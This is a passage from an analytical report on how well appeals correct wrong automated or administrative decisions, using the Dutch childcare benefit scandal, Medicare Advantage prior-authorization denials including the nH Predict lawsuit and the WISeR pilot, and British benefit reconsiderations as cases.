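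The statute did not specify what should happen to parents who could account for only part of the money. Under the department's reading, which became known as "all or nothing", anyone who could not prove payment of the full year's costs had no right to any benefit for that year. The court accepted this reading in 2011, in cases where parents had little or no proof, and kept applying it in later cases where smaller amounts were unproven. Raad van State lists examples, some of which appear below.

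| Date of ruling | Benefit paid for the year | Amount parents could not account for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | €60,000 | €58,400 | 97% |
| August 2016 | €34,500 | €10,001 | 29% |
| October 2017 | €16,142 | €7,292 | 45% |
| January 2018 | €17,061 | €190 | 1% |
| October 2019 | €15,937 | €2,174 | 14% |

On the strict reading, neither the parents in the first row nor those in the last were entitled to any benefit. The last row comes from one of the two cases in which the court abandoned that reading. Critics often cite a parent who had to repay thousands of euros because of €190, although the court's working group has qualified that account.

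### What the risk model did

From 2013 the department also used a risk-classification model, trained by machine learning on past applications that staff had found correct or incorrect. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model compared each new application, or change to an existing one, with those examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. The model then gave it a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores, which meant 100 a month according to one account and, in principle, all those above 0.8 according to another.

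The employee who received a file could not see which indicators had produced its score, but could hold back the payment and ask the parent for documents before deciding. Applications that had not been flagged went through automatically. The fully automated decisions were therefore mostly favourable, while the adverse decisions were made by employees who knew that the software had flagged a file as suspicious but not why.

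One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being non-Dutch raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score without other indicators. The regulator could document this use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it went back to 2013. The department dropped the indicator when retraining showed it no longer helped predict errors.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found three unlawful uses of nationality. The department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud, for example by requesting monthly lists of applicants' nationalities to spot unusual activity. The regulator also judged the last two uses discriminatory, and it later fined the finance minister €2.75 million.

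NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that more than 1.4 million people were still on file with a second nationality in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the benefit. The regulator's findings do not support the claim about their chances as it applies to the model, because the model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch.

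The model can explain only part of the scandal, because large-scale recovery began after 2009 and the court accepted the strict reading in 2011, two years before the model existed. Many of the harshest cases came from a fraud team that investigated childminding agencies and, through them, their clients. In one investigation, the department abruptly stopped the benefits of 232 families. The model influenced which applications were checked, while the strict reading determined how much a family had to repay if there was a gap in its paperwork. Under a proportionate rule, a high score would usually have meant a delay and a request for receipts. The discrimination also did harm by making foreign parents more likely to be checked, and so more likely to have a gap discovered.

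The case is therefore weak evidence that automation erodes contestation. Its value for measurement lies in how the reviewers behaved.

### Why the highest court agreed with the department

Parents first had to file an objection with the department itself, then appeal to a district court, and then to the Council of State. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, De Bellis's comparative study of eleven legal systems, reports that Dutch scholars see the compulsory objection stage as a good way to catch errors in automated decisions early. It works for errors such as a lost receipt or a wrong date, but does not help when the internal reviewer applies the same mistaken rule as the original decision-maker.

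The Council of State received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit between 2008 and 2020 and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 rulings concerned decisions to set the benefit at zero. The court issued 768 rulings from 2013 to 2015, its busiest period, and three in 2020. Parents won on several side issues. In June 2016, the court limited recovery to five years and barred the tax authority from reclaiming benefit over rounding differences. But it did not abandon the strict reading until October 2019.

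The court had reasons for its position. The law made the parents' own contribution a core condition, and the department argued that if it reclaimed only the missing contribution, parents would have little incentive to pay it because checks were rare. Parliament had deliberately left out a hardship clause, which would have allowed the rules to be relaxed when their effect on someone was unreasonably harsh. The Council of State's own advisory division had warned that mass schemes like this one needed such a clause. Meanwhile, newspapers and members of parliament were demanding tougher action after a criminal gang had used people brought from Bulgaria to collect Dutch benefits. A minority of legal scholars still think the court read the statute correctly.

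But in 2019 the court dropped the strict reading and interpreted the same provisions in a way that allowed it to apply the general principle that a decision's consequences must be proportionate to its purpose. Parliament added hardship provisions only afterwards, so the statute's wording had evidently not required the strict reading. The review describes the obstacle as a legal trap of the court's own making.

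The district court in Rotterdam was already applying a proportionate reading years earlier, when it wrote to the Council of State to explain why. Judges from both levels discussed the letter in February 2014, but the court never received an answer, and the Council's rulings did not address its arguments. The Council debated the strict reading intensively in 2014 and again in 2016, but some of its members and lawyers later recalled that colleagues stressed consistency so strongly that it was hard to voice discomfort with the outcome of a particular case. More than sixty judges took part in childcare benefit rulings.

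In the Robodebt case, thirty-two months passed between the first ruling against averaging and a change in the rule. The closest Dutch equivalent is the period from the Rotterdam court's proportionate rulings to October 2019. Even counting only from the February 2014 meeting, that period lasted five years and eight months.

### What the judges did not see

The judges also had poor information about what repayment demands would do to families. When they asked, the department's representatives routinely answered that parents could pay in 24 monthly instalments based on their means, and that the department would not collect the rest. But the department denied this arrangement to parents it held guilty of intent or gross negligence. For other parents, the calculation of what they could afford left out some debts, so even those with a payment plan could still face forced collection. Disputes about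 collection went to the civil courts, so the administrative judges rarely saw the consequences of the debts they had upheld.

Parents and their lawyers also complained that papers they had sent to the department were missing from the court file, and in some cases the court let them submit the evidence again. Other investigations established that the department had withheld documents. Raad van State adds that this did not come to light in the appeals before its own judges, but that offers limited reassurance because a judge cannot easily notice a document that nobody has supplied.

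The risk profiles, the use of nationality and the department's blacklist did not come up on appeal either. The court's review notes that parents had not complained about them, but parents could hardly complain about a score they did not know existed. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it held no data on second nationalities and did not select people for checks by nationality. The head of the benefits department admitted only in April 2019 that this was incorrect or incomplete. A parent asking the same question had little chance of getting a correct answer if even a regulator with legal powers to demand information could be misinformed. De Bellis reports that Dutch case law now obliges authorities to disclose the data and assumptions behind an automated decision, but it is less clear that this duty would cover a score that only selected someone for a human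 check.

The district courts reviewed their own conduct in October 2021. Most of their judges recalled that between 2010 and 2014 they had seen little reason to doubt the department, because many parents in those early cases had no proof of payment. This suggests that deference can develop when early cases are weak. Judges formed their view of the typical case from them, and the Council of State based a general rule on them before it had seen the stronger ones.

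The parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 was harsher, concluding that the administrative courts had for years helped to sustain a merciless practice that the law did not require, and had neglected their duty to protect individual citizens. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law"), the February 2024 report of a second parliamentary inquiry, faulted parliament, government and the courts. The Venice Commission, a Council of Europe body of constitutional experts, also criticised all three, but thought that rule-of-law mechanisms had worked in the end. For a parent who received a demand in 2011, this took at least eight years.

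### A low overturn rate with two possible causes

Suppose 100 parents appeal and 60 of them can prove most of their costs. A court that applies the strict reading overturns none of the decisions, while one that applies a proportionate reading overturns 60. The department's decisions are the same in both cases, but someone who saw only the first figure might conclude that they were accurate.

The Dutch judges lowered the overturn rate by deferring to the agency's interpretation of the law and its account of the facts, much as the invented reviewers in the first section lowered it by trusting software. Comparing overturn rates before and after the department introduced its model in 2013 would have revealed little about the model, because the court applied the strict reading throughout.

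The Rotterdam example suggests a test that researchers can run without knowing the true error rate. If two courts receive similar cases from the same agency and one overturns far more decisions than the other, at least one of them is getting many cases wrong. The comparison would not show which court is wrong, but it would have given researchers a reason to look closely at childcare benefit in 2014. The test works only while the courts are free to disagree. Once lower courts follow the highest court's reading of the law, their overturn rates converge, and a uniformly low rate then looks like confirmation that the agency's decisions are correct.

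Settlements distort the figures further. From 2015 the Council of State increasingly steered the parties towards a deal, such as a new and more favourable decision or a payment plan. It did so in about 100 cases, roughly a tenth of those in which the benefit had been set at zero. Nobody registered these settlements, and the district courts did not hear of them, so the reviewers reconstructed the number from case files. If the court recorded settled appeals as withdrawn, they would make up about two-thirds of the 154 withdrawals between 2015 and 2020. An overturn rate based on rulings omits all these settlements, although the parent got something in many of them. The court itself concluded that settling individual cases kept it from fixing the rule. The judges were trying to be kind, whereas the Australian government had cancelled debts to avoid a judgment.

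A ruling in the parents' favour could also fail to help other families. On 8 March 2017, the Council of State held that the department had acted carelessly and against its own rules when it abruptly stopped payments to clients of one childminding agency in Eindhoven. These parents had lost at both earlier stages. The ruling prompted Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, to write an internal memo. According to a later reconstruction by the accountancy firm PwC, the tax authority did nothing with the memo.

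### Estimating the correction rate afterwards

Researchers cannot calculate a correction rate from appeal records alone, but they can estimate one retrospectively using a compensation scheme. They can divide the number of people whose decisions were corrected at the time by the number of people the scheme later recognises as victims.

By 2025 the Dutch state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied. The roughly 100 settlements at the Council of State amount to about 0.25% of 40,000. This understates what the court corrected, since parents also won some rulings on side issues. But even if all 1,875 appeals had succeeded, each brought by a different recognised victim, the court would have reached fewer than 5% of recognised victims. These figures cover only the last stage of review. A correction rate for the whole system would also need to include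 decisions that the department reversed on objection and those that the district courts overturned.

The number of recognised victims is only a rough count of wrong decisions. The state pays each recognised parent at least €30,000, whatever the size of the original error, and designed the scheme to spare people another ordeal of proof. In its advisory role, the Raad van State described a proposed extension as coarse-grained and generous. Some recipients may therefore have suffered little or no legal wrong, while other victims never applied. Some also qualified for reasons that an appeal about the strict reading would not have addressed, such as a refused payment plan. Moderate errors in the count make little difference. If a fifth of the recognised parents had received a lawful decision, the 100 settlements would still equal only about 0.3% of the rest.

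The larger drawback is the delay. Until October 2019, an auditor who applied the law as the highest court read it would have approved most of the strict decisions. The data became available only after the court changed its reading and the state set up a compensation scheme, invited applications and assessed them one by one. For someone wronged in 2011, that took more than a decade. The compensation operation was still running in 2026, seven years after the court changed its reading. An estimate of this kind can show how badly a past system failed, but it comes too late to warn anyone while the system is still in use.

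## Medicare Advantage: insurers' denials, appeals and reversals

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, an American health insurance programme, must report how many requests for care they deny, how many of those denials people appeal, and how many appeals succeed. These figures on contestation come out every year while the programme is running.

Medicare is public health insurance, mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the federal government pays for care directly. In Medicare Advantage, which had 33 million members in 2024, it pays private insurers to provide coverage. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some services, usually expensive ones such as hospital stays, nursing facilities and chemotherapy. The insurer must agree that the care is medically necessary before it will pay. Since 2024, insurers have had to follow the same coverage criteria as traditional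 Medicare, so an independent doctor could in principle check whether a denial was wrong.

A patient or doctor who disputes a denied request first asks the insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent review body. The later stages are a hearing before an administrative law judge and then review by the Medicare Appeals Council. Patients whose insurer stops paying for a nursing stay already under way have a separate route, an appeal to an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization. The automatic referral to independent review removes a step at which people might drop out. By contrast, Robodebt debtors who lost an internal review had to file again to reach the tribunal.

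Insurers use AI to help review requests, and some use predictive software to estimate how long a patient will need care. Analysts at KFF, a health policy research organisation, think such technology partly explains how fast insurers now decide. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers took a median of about one day to respond to a standard request in 2025, when the rules allowed 14 days.

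### Denials and appeals from 2019 to 2024

The main series comes from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which uses data that insurers send to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare. Some of the table's details for earlier years come from two reports on previous KFF analyses: Axios' *Medicare Advantage plans denied 2M prior authorization requests* (2023) and *KFF* (2025), a news item from the American Hospital Association (AHA). The appeal rate is the share of denied requests that were appealed to the insurer, and the overturn rate includes partial reversals. The last column is calculated from the others.

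| Year | Requests denied | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Denials nobody appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 7.5% | over 80% | – |
| 2021 | about 2 million | 6% | about 11% | 82% | about 1.8 million |
| 2023 | 3.2 million | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 2.8 million |
| 2024 | 4.1 million | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 3.6 million |

The appeal rate had reached about 11% by 2021 and has changed little since. The number of unappealed denials doubled between 2021 and 2024, mainly because insurers handled more requests and denied a larger share of them. The denial rate has no clear trend. It was 7.4% in 2022, then dipped and rose again.

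These figures are some evidence against erosion. Insurers reversed about 9.3% of all their denials on appeal in 2024 (11.5% appealed × 80.7% overturned), up from about 6% in 2019, assuming an overturn rate of 81% that year. By the identity in the first section, the correction rate is this percentage divided by the error rate, which is the share of denials that were wrong. The correction rate therefore fell between 2019 and 2024 only if the error rate rose by more than half. That would be a large increase, and it could have happened only if less than about two-thirds of denials were wrong in 2019.

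### The 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed

In 2024 people appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million denials. Insurers overturned about 380,000 of these and upheld the rest. The other 3.6 million denials were never appealed. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, insurers wrongly denied about 2.9 million more requests for care that year, in full or in part.

This extrapolation is unsafe because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Appealing takes time, so doctors and patients are more likely to do it when they expect to win, which would make the appealed denials wrong more often than the rest. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or have nobody to do it for them.

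Without an assumption about who appeals, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. The low figure counts only the 380,000 reversals as wrong, and the high figure adds every unappealed denial. Narrowing the range requires knowing how much more likely people were to appeal a wrong denial than a correct one. The next table shows the results for four possible answers, assuming that insurers decided every appeal correctly.

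| Likelihood of appealing a wrong denial, relative to a correct one | Share of denials that were wrong | Wrong denials nobody appealed | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 89% | 3.3 million | 10% |
| Equally likely | 81% | 2.9 million | 11.5% |
| Five times as likely | 46% | 1.5 million | 20% |
| Ten times as likely | 29% | 0.8 million | 31% |

All four rows fit the published figures equally well. The second row is the simple extrapolation, in which the correction rate equals the appeal rate. The third row uses the same ratio as the invented agency before it automated. Even in the last row, 800,000 wrong denials a year go uncorrected.

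Even the lower bound of 9% is open to question, because a reversal does not prove that the original denial was wrong. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked required documents. The insurer may then have been right to deny it, but the patient still waited for care that the insurer later approved.

Insurers may also reverse denials because any they uphold on appeal go automatically to an independent body. The inspector general of the federal health department has suggested that this referral gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal. In 2025, 67% of appeals against standard denials succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act. The other two programmes have no automatic external review. If the referral explains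 the difference, it is an example of Pettit's inhibitory control. However, the three programmes cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The success rate of appeals varies with the type of treatment. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of traditional Medicare's prior authorization denials, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. The rate was 64% for medical equipment such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, but 22% for certain hospital outpatient procedures. A change in the mix of treatments could therefore change a programme's overturn rate even if its reviewers' accuracy stayed the same.

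### Comparing insurers and years

Denial rates can mislead for a similar reason. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied the largest share of requests and Elevance the smallest, but UnitedHealth also received far fewer requests per member. Multiplying the two figures gives denials per member, and the insurers compare differently on that measure.

| Insurer | Requests per member | Denial rate | Denials per 100 members |
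|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth | 1.0 | 12.8% | 13 |
| Humana | 2.2 | 5.8% | 13 |
| Elevance | 3.0 | 4.2% | 13 |
| Centene | 2.9 | 12.3% | 36 |

An insurer that requires authorization for many routine treatments and approves almost all of them will report a low denial rate, but its members may receive as many denials as those of a competitor with a higher rate. Appeal rates varied even more, from 1.6% of denials at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, and Kaiser reversed 51%.

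The figures for 2025 come from a different dataset than those for 2024, so they do not continue the series. They look worse than the 2024 figures, with insurers denying 12% of standard requests and only 67% of appeals succeeding.

| | 2019–2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Data that insurers send to CMS | Percentages that insurers post on their own websites |
| Insurers | All in Medicare Advantage | The six largest, with reports covering 69% of members |
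| How KFF combined them | Added up requests | Averaged percentages, weighted by membership |
| Denial rate | All requests | Standard requests (10% for urgent ones) |
| Overturn rate | Appeals to the insurer | Appeals on standard requests, with all levels combined under CMS guidance |

The change in weighting alone could account for part of the increase in the denial rate. For example, if UnitedHealth and Elevance had the same number of members in 2024, their combined denial rate would be 6.4% when weighted by requests, because Elevance handled three times as many, but 8.5% when weighted by membership, with no change in any patient's result. Some of the rise may still be real, because UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of all requests in 2024 and 17% of standard requests in 2025. Its denial rate for urgent requests was only slightly lower, so excluding them does not seem to explain the whole difference.

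### What American insurers must publish

A rule that CMS issued in 2024 required insurers in Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the federally run marketplaces to post their first figures, for 2025, by 31 March 2026. They must publish the shares of requests they approved and denied, the share approved after appeal, and their average and median response times. They do not have to publish the number of requests or appeals, so when an insurer reports that 0% of denials were overturned, readers cannot tell whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

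The rule therefore makes the overturn rate public but not the appeal rate, and both are needed to calculate the share of denials an insurer reversed. Medicare Advantage insurers still send CMS the numbers needed to calculate it. For Medicaid and the marketplaces, the posted percentages are the first uniform federal figures on prior authorization. No public data exist for the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with insurance through their job.

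KFF also had trouble finding the reports, and could not locate one insurer's marketplace figures. CMS responded in July 2026 by specifying that a page does not count as public if visitors cannot reach it through ordinary navigation. A rule proposed in 2026 would also require insurers to publish the underlying numbers, including how many requests remained denied after appeal. It would not require a breakdown by type of treatment, although CMS plans to collect one from Medicare Advantage insurers starting in 2027.

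More detailed figures can help a state correct a rule without any patient having to win an appeal. In 2025 Massachusetts required insurers to report the number of requests and denials for each category of service. It then banned prior authorization for a range of treatments, including some for which insurers had received many requests and approved nearly all.

None of the federal datasets identifies which denials involved AI, so researchers cannot use them to compare appeal or overturn rates for AI-assisted and human decisions, or to test whether those rates changed when an insurer adopted a new tool. The *Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025*, a bill before Congress, would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of technology such as AI. That requirement would still need a clear definition of what counts as help,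 as a dispute over UnitedHealth's software shows.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023 the estates of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had cut short payments for nursing care by relying on a program called nH Predict. According to their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the program compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients, and predicts how long the patient will need care. The plaintiffs say that managers set staff a target of keeping nursing stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined those who deviated.

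News coverage of the case often repeats the complaint's claims that the model has a 90% error rate and that only 0.2% of patients appeal, but neither figure measures what it appears to.

The 90% figure is an overturn rate. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they believe but cannot yet prove, that insurers' internal reviewers or administrative law judges reverse more than 90% of patients' denials. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) adds, citing a senator's statement, that people win over 80% of appeals against prior authorization denials. That is close to KFF's figure for all Medicare Advantage insurers, whatever software they use.

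The 0.2% figure comes from a KFF study of marketplace plans in 2021, not Medicare Advantage. People in Medicare Advantage appealed about 11% of prior authorization denials that year. Neither number covers appeals against ending a nursing stay, which patients can take to an outside body.

The low appeal rate claimed also makes the claimed reversal rate weak evidence of how many denials were wrong. If 0.2% of patients appealed and 90% of them won, the reversals would amount to 0.18% of denials. The true error rate could then be anything from 0.18% to almost 100%, because 99.8% of denials would not have been appealed.

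The plaintiffs won well under 90% of their own appeals, but these eight people are not a random sample, and neither are the patients who appeal. Carol Clemens and Frank Chester Perry each lost several appeals to outside reviewers. Glennette Kell, who had pins in her leg to immobilise it, won an appeal on 27 September 2023, but the insurer had sent her a second denial the day before. She appealed again and lost twice, and says she paid about $10,000 to stay in the facility. Her first appeal would still count as a success in the statistics. The plaintiffs allege that the company instructs staff to issue a new denial immediately after each successful appeal, so that patients have to start again.

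They also allege that the company usually concedes when a case goes before an administrative law judge, so that no case reaches the Medicare Appeals Council. If true, this would resemble the Australian government's attempts to cancel individual debts before a court could rule on them.

UnitedHealth denies that the software decides anything, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive in 2023 that the case had no merit. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who make every denial and, the company says, do not rely on nH Predict when doing so. Coordinators use the predictions to plan a patient's discharge and to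 help set dates for reviewing whether the stay is still necessary.

On this account, nH Predict would influence when someone examines a file rather than what they decide, much as the Dutch risk model did. That could still affect the number of denials, because an earlier review gives a doctor an earlier chance to end the stay, even if the doctor never sees the prediction. What is reported under the bill would depend on whether such a denial counts as "AI-assisted."

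A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the most direct evidence that something changed, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the software and how much from the people using it, because the company brought in naviHealth's staff and program in the same month.

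The case may not establish how many denials were medically wrong either, even if the plaintiffs win. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

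In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose more about how it developed and used nH Predict, along with documents on staff incentives and government investigations. The order did not decide whether the company uses the program to make coverage decisions. It also let the company withhold the source code and the data and rules behind the predictions, so the plaintiffs will have to make their case from documents about the model without being able to test it.

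By August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence to the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance, according to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) schedules the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, more than four years after it began. Estates represented two of the eight named plaintiffs in April 2024 and five by August 2026, according to the list of parties in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026).

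### The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare

A federal pilot offers a better chance to observe the effect of a new review system because it operates in only some states. On 1 January 2026 CMS launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there now need prior authorization for 41 services that traditional Medicare used to cover without it, such as epidural steroid injections for back pain. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS encourages them to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial.

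Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six states in Medicare's prior-authorization pilot with those from the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural injections in the first six months than trends elsewhere would have predicted, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). Use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower. The gap narrowed after the first three months.

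Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the decline. He also notes that the records were not limited to Medicare patients. The effect on people subject to the pilot may therefore have been larger.

Neprash says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also cannot isolate the effect of AI, because the pilot states received prior authorization, AI tools and private reviewers at once, while the comparison states had none of them for these services. Testing the AI would require a third group of states in which people reviewed the same requests without it.

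Some of the patients behind the fall in treatment went without because a company denied the request, but others may have gone without because their doctor decided not to ask. The measures used so far miss this second group. These patients have no denial to appeal, so they are not counted in any appeal, overturn or correction rate. An insurer could improve all three rates by making requests so tedious that doctors submitted only the clearest cases.

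Contesting a WISeR denial is also unusually risky. A doctor can resubmit the request, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the doctor can formally appeal only after providing the treatment and submitting a claim. The doctor therefore risks not being paid, and patients who need an expensive procedure are unlikely to find a doctor willing to take that risk.

This weakens one of the pilot's main safeguards. The companies earn a share of Medicare's savings, but lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. In traditional Medicare's existing prior authorization programmes, appeals reversed about 1.8% of denials in 2022. At that rate, a company would keep its payment for about 98 of every 100 denials. CMS also adjusts the companies' pay based on quality measures, which may do more to deter careless denials.

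Early figures from Texas suggest that physician review matters. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that reviewers approved about 62% of requests at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians thus approved more than half of the requests that initially failed. The figures do not show whether software or a person made the first assessment.

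Other evidence about the pilot became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for it. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the group describes widespread delays and denials and reports of harm to patients. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson examined a later batch of letters from CMS to four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters, and the one in Washington had sent some that were blank or incomplete.

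These failures affect the first step in challenging a decision, which is learning of it. The New Jersey company took responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. The Arizona company blamed technical problems during a rushed start and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. The letters cover only the first three months and do not show whether any patient lost necessary care. But in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. According to Senator Cantwell's office, one patient there, a retired mailman named Edgerly, waited more than seven weeks for an injection that the reviewers first denied and then approved.

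The pilot could still provide the comparison that Medicare Advantage lacks, because six companies are reviewing the same kinds of request under the same coverage rules. If CMS published each company's denials, resubmissions and appeals, and had independent doctors re-examine a random sample of each company's denials, researchers could calculate a correction rate for each. In June 2026, Democratic lawmakers were still asking CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

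Opponents have also tried to end the pilot through Congress. In June a House committee approved a ban on funding WISeR, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026.

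## British benefit appeals: why the number of appeals rises and falls

Appeals against British benefit decisions fell by 79% between early 2013 and early 2014, and rose by 55% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The fall followed a change in procedure that involved no AI. If the government had introduced new decision software in either period, people could easily have blamed the software for the fall or rise. Britain publishes enough information about the stages around an appeal to show what else affects the number of appeals.

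### From the decision to the tribunal

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most benefits for disabled and working-age people in England and Wales. Of these, Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of a long-term disability, produces the most appeals. DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) describes how PIP claims are decided. The claimant fills in a questionnaire about everyday tasks such as washing and preparing food. A health professional working for a contractor then assesses the claimant and recommends a points score, and a DWP case manager makes the decision.

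A claimant who disagrees has one month to ask for a Mandatory Reconsideration, an internal review by a different DWP official. If that fails, they can appeal to the independent First-tier Tribunal, where medical or disability experts often sit with the judge. A second appeal, to the Upper Tribunal, mainly concerns errors of law. Unlike in Medicare Advantage, no case moves on to outside review automatically.

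DWP can also change a decision in the claimant's favour after they have appealed but before the hearing. Officials call this a "lapsed" appeal. The tribunal's overturn rate excludes these cases.

### The fall after October 2013

Claimants could once appeal straight to the tribunal. The government made reconsideration compulsory for PIP and Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, when it introduced them in April 2013. For DWP's other benefits, the requirement applied to decisions dated on or after 28 October 2013, according to DWP's *Appeals process changes Q and A* (2013).

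The first row below comes from *Latest tribunal service statistics published*, a report of the official figures by the advice site Benefits and Work. The second comes from DWP's *Minister welcomes sharp fall in appeals against benefit decisions* (2014). The third column is calculated from the others.

| Quarter | Appeals received | Same quarter a year earlier | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2013 | 79,865 | about 131,000 | −39% |
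| January to March 2014 | 32,546 | about 155,000 | −79% |

Some of the early fall was only a delay, because disputes that would have gone to the tribunal were waiting for an internal review, called mandatory reconsideration. But the delay can't explain why appeals stayed low. Appeals about Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people too ill to work, were still 86% lower in July to September 2014 than a year earlier. By the end of 2014, DWP had cleared 98% of the reconsideration requests made up to October, according to its *Mandatory Reconsiderations, requests and decisions to October 2014, Great Britain* (2014).

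Other things changed at about the same time. The Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration* (2016), a study by the government's independent advisers on benefits, notes that ESA appeals had been falling since 2012, perhaps because DWP was finding fewer people fit for work. Legal aid for benefit advice in England and Wales fell from 88,378 cases in 2012/13 to 145 the following year.

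Housing Benefit claimants did not have to ask for a reconsideration before appealing, and their appeals did not fall in the same way. They had also lost legal aid, so the legal aid cut is unlikely to be the main explanation for the fall in DWP appeals. Tax credit appeals, however, rose at first after the tax authority made reconsideration compulsory in April 2014. They later fell, but in 2016 they were still above their 2012–13 level. Compulsory reconsideration can therefore cut appeals sharply, as it very probably did at DWP, but it does not always.

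### Errors corrected earlier, or people giving up

The minister responsible, Mike Penning, welcomed the fall and credited "getting more decisions right the first time". If reconsideration had been settling disputes early, there should have been about as many requests for reconsideration as there had previously been appeals, and a large share of the requests should have succeeded.

Neither happened. DWP recorded 177,000 requests for mandatory reconsideration in roughly the first year. In the six months before the change, people had lodged 188,273 appeals about ESA alone, according to Benefits and Work's *Over 50% fall in ESA challenges under mandatory reconsideration dirty tricks system*. Reconsideration requests also succeeded less often than tribunal appeals. The Committee's figures for ESA run from the start of the reform to spring 2016.

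| Stage | What the claimant disputed | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration, ESA | Being found fit for work (203,600 cases) | 10% |
| Reconsideration, ESA | Being placed in the wrong ESA group (48,900) | 46% |
| Reconsideration, ESA | Refusal for missing an assessment or similar (43,100) | 29% |
| Reconsideration, PIP, January 2016 | Any PIP decision | 16% |
| Tribunal, ESA, 2015/16 | Any ESA decision | 58% |
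| Tribunal, PIP, 2015/16 | Any PIP decision | 57–63% |

Overall, about 19% of the ESA reconsiderations changed the decision. If everyone who would have appealed under the old rules had asked for a reconsideration, and every success had ended the dispute, ESA appeals would have fallen by about 19%, but they fell by 86%. The rest of the fall must have come from fewer adverse decisions, people who never asked for a reconsideration, and people whose reconsideration failed and who did not go on to appeal.

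There is plenty of testimony that people gave up. More than 80 organisations and individuals responded to the Committee's consultation. Advisers described helpline staff telling callers that there was no point in asking for a reconsideration without new medical evidence. One reported that DWP rejected a request the same afternoon, although the claimant had promised to send more evidence. People who were too ill to work also lost income during disputes because of the reform. Previously, they received a basic rate of ESA once they had appealed. After the reform, they received nothing until DWP had finished its review, unless they claimed Jobseeker's Allowance, which required them to declare that they were fit for work. Many were reluctant to sign a statement that contradicted their case.

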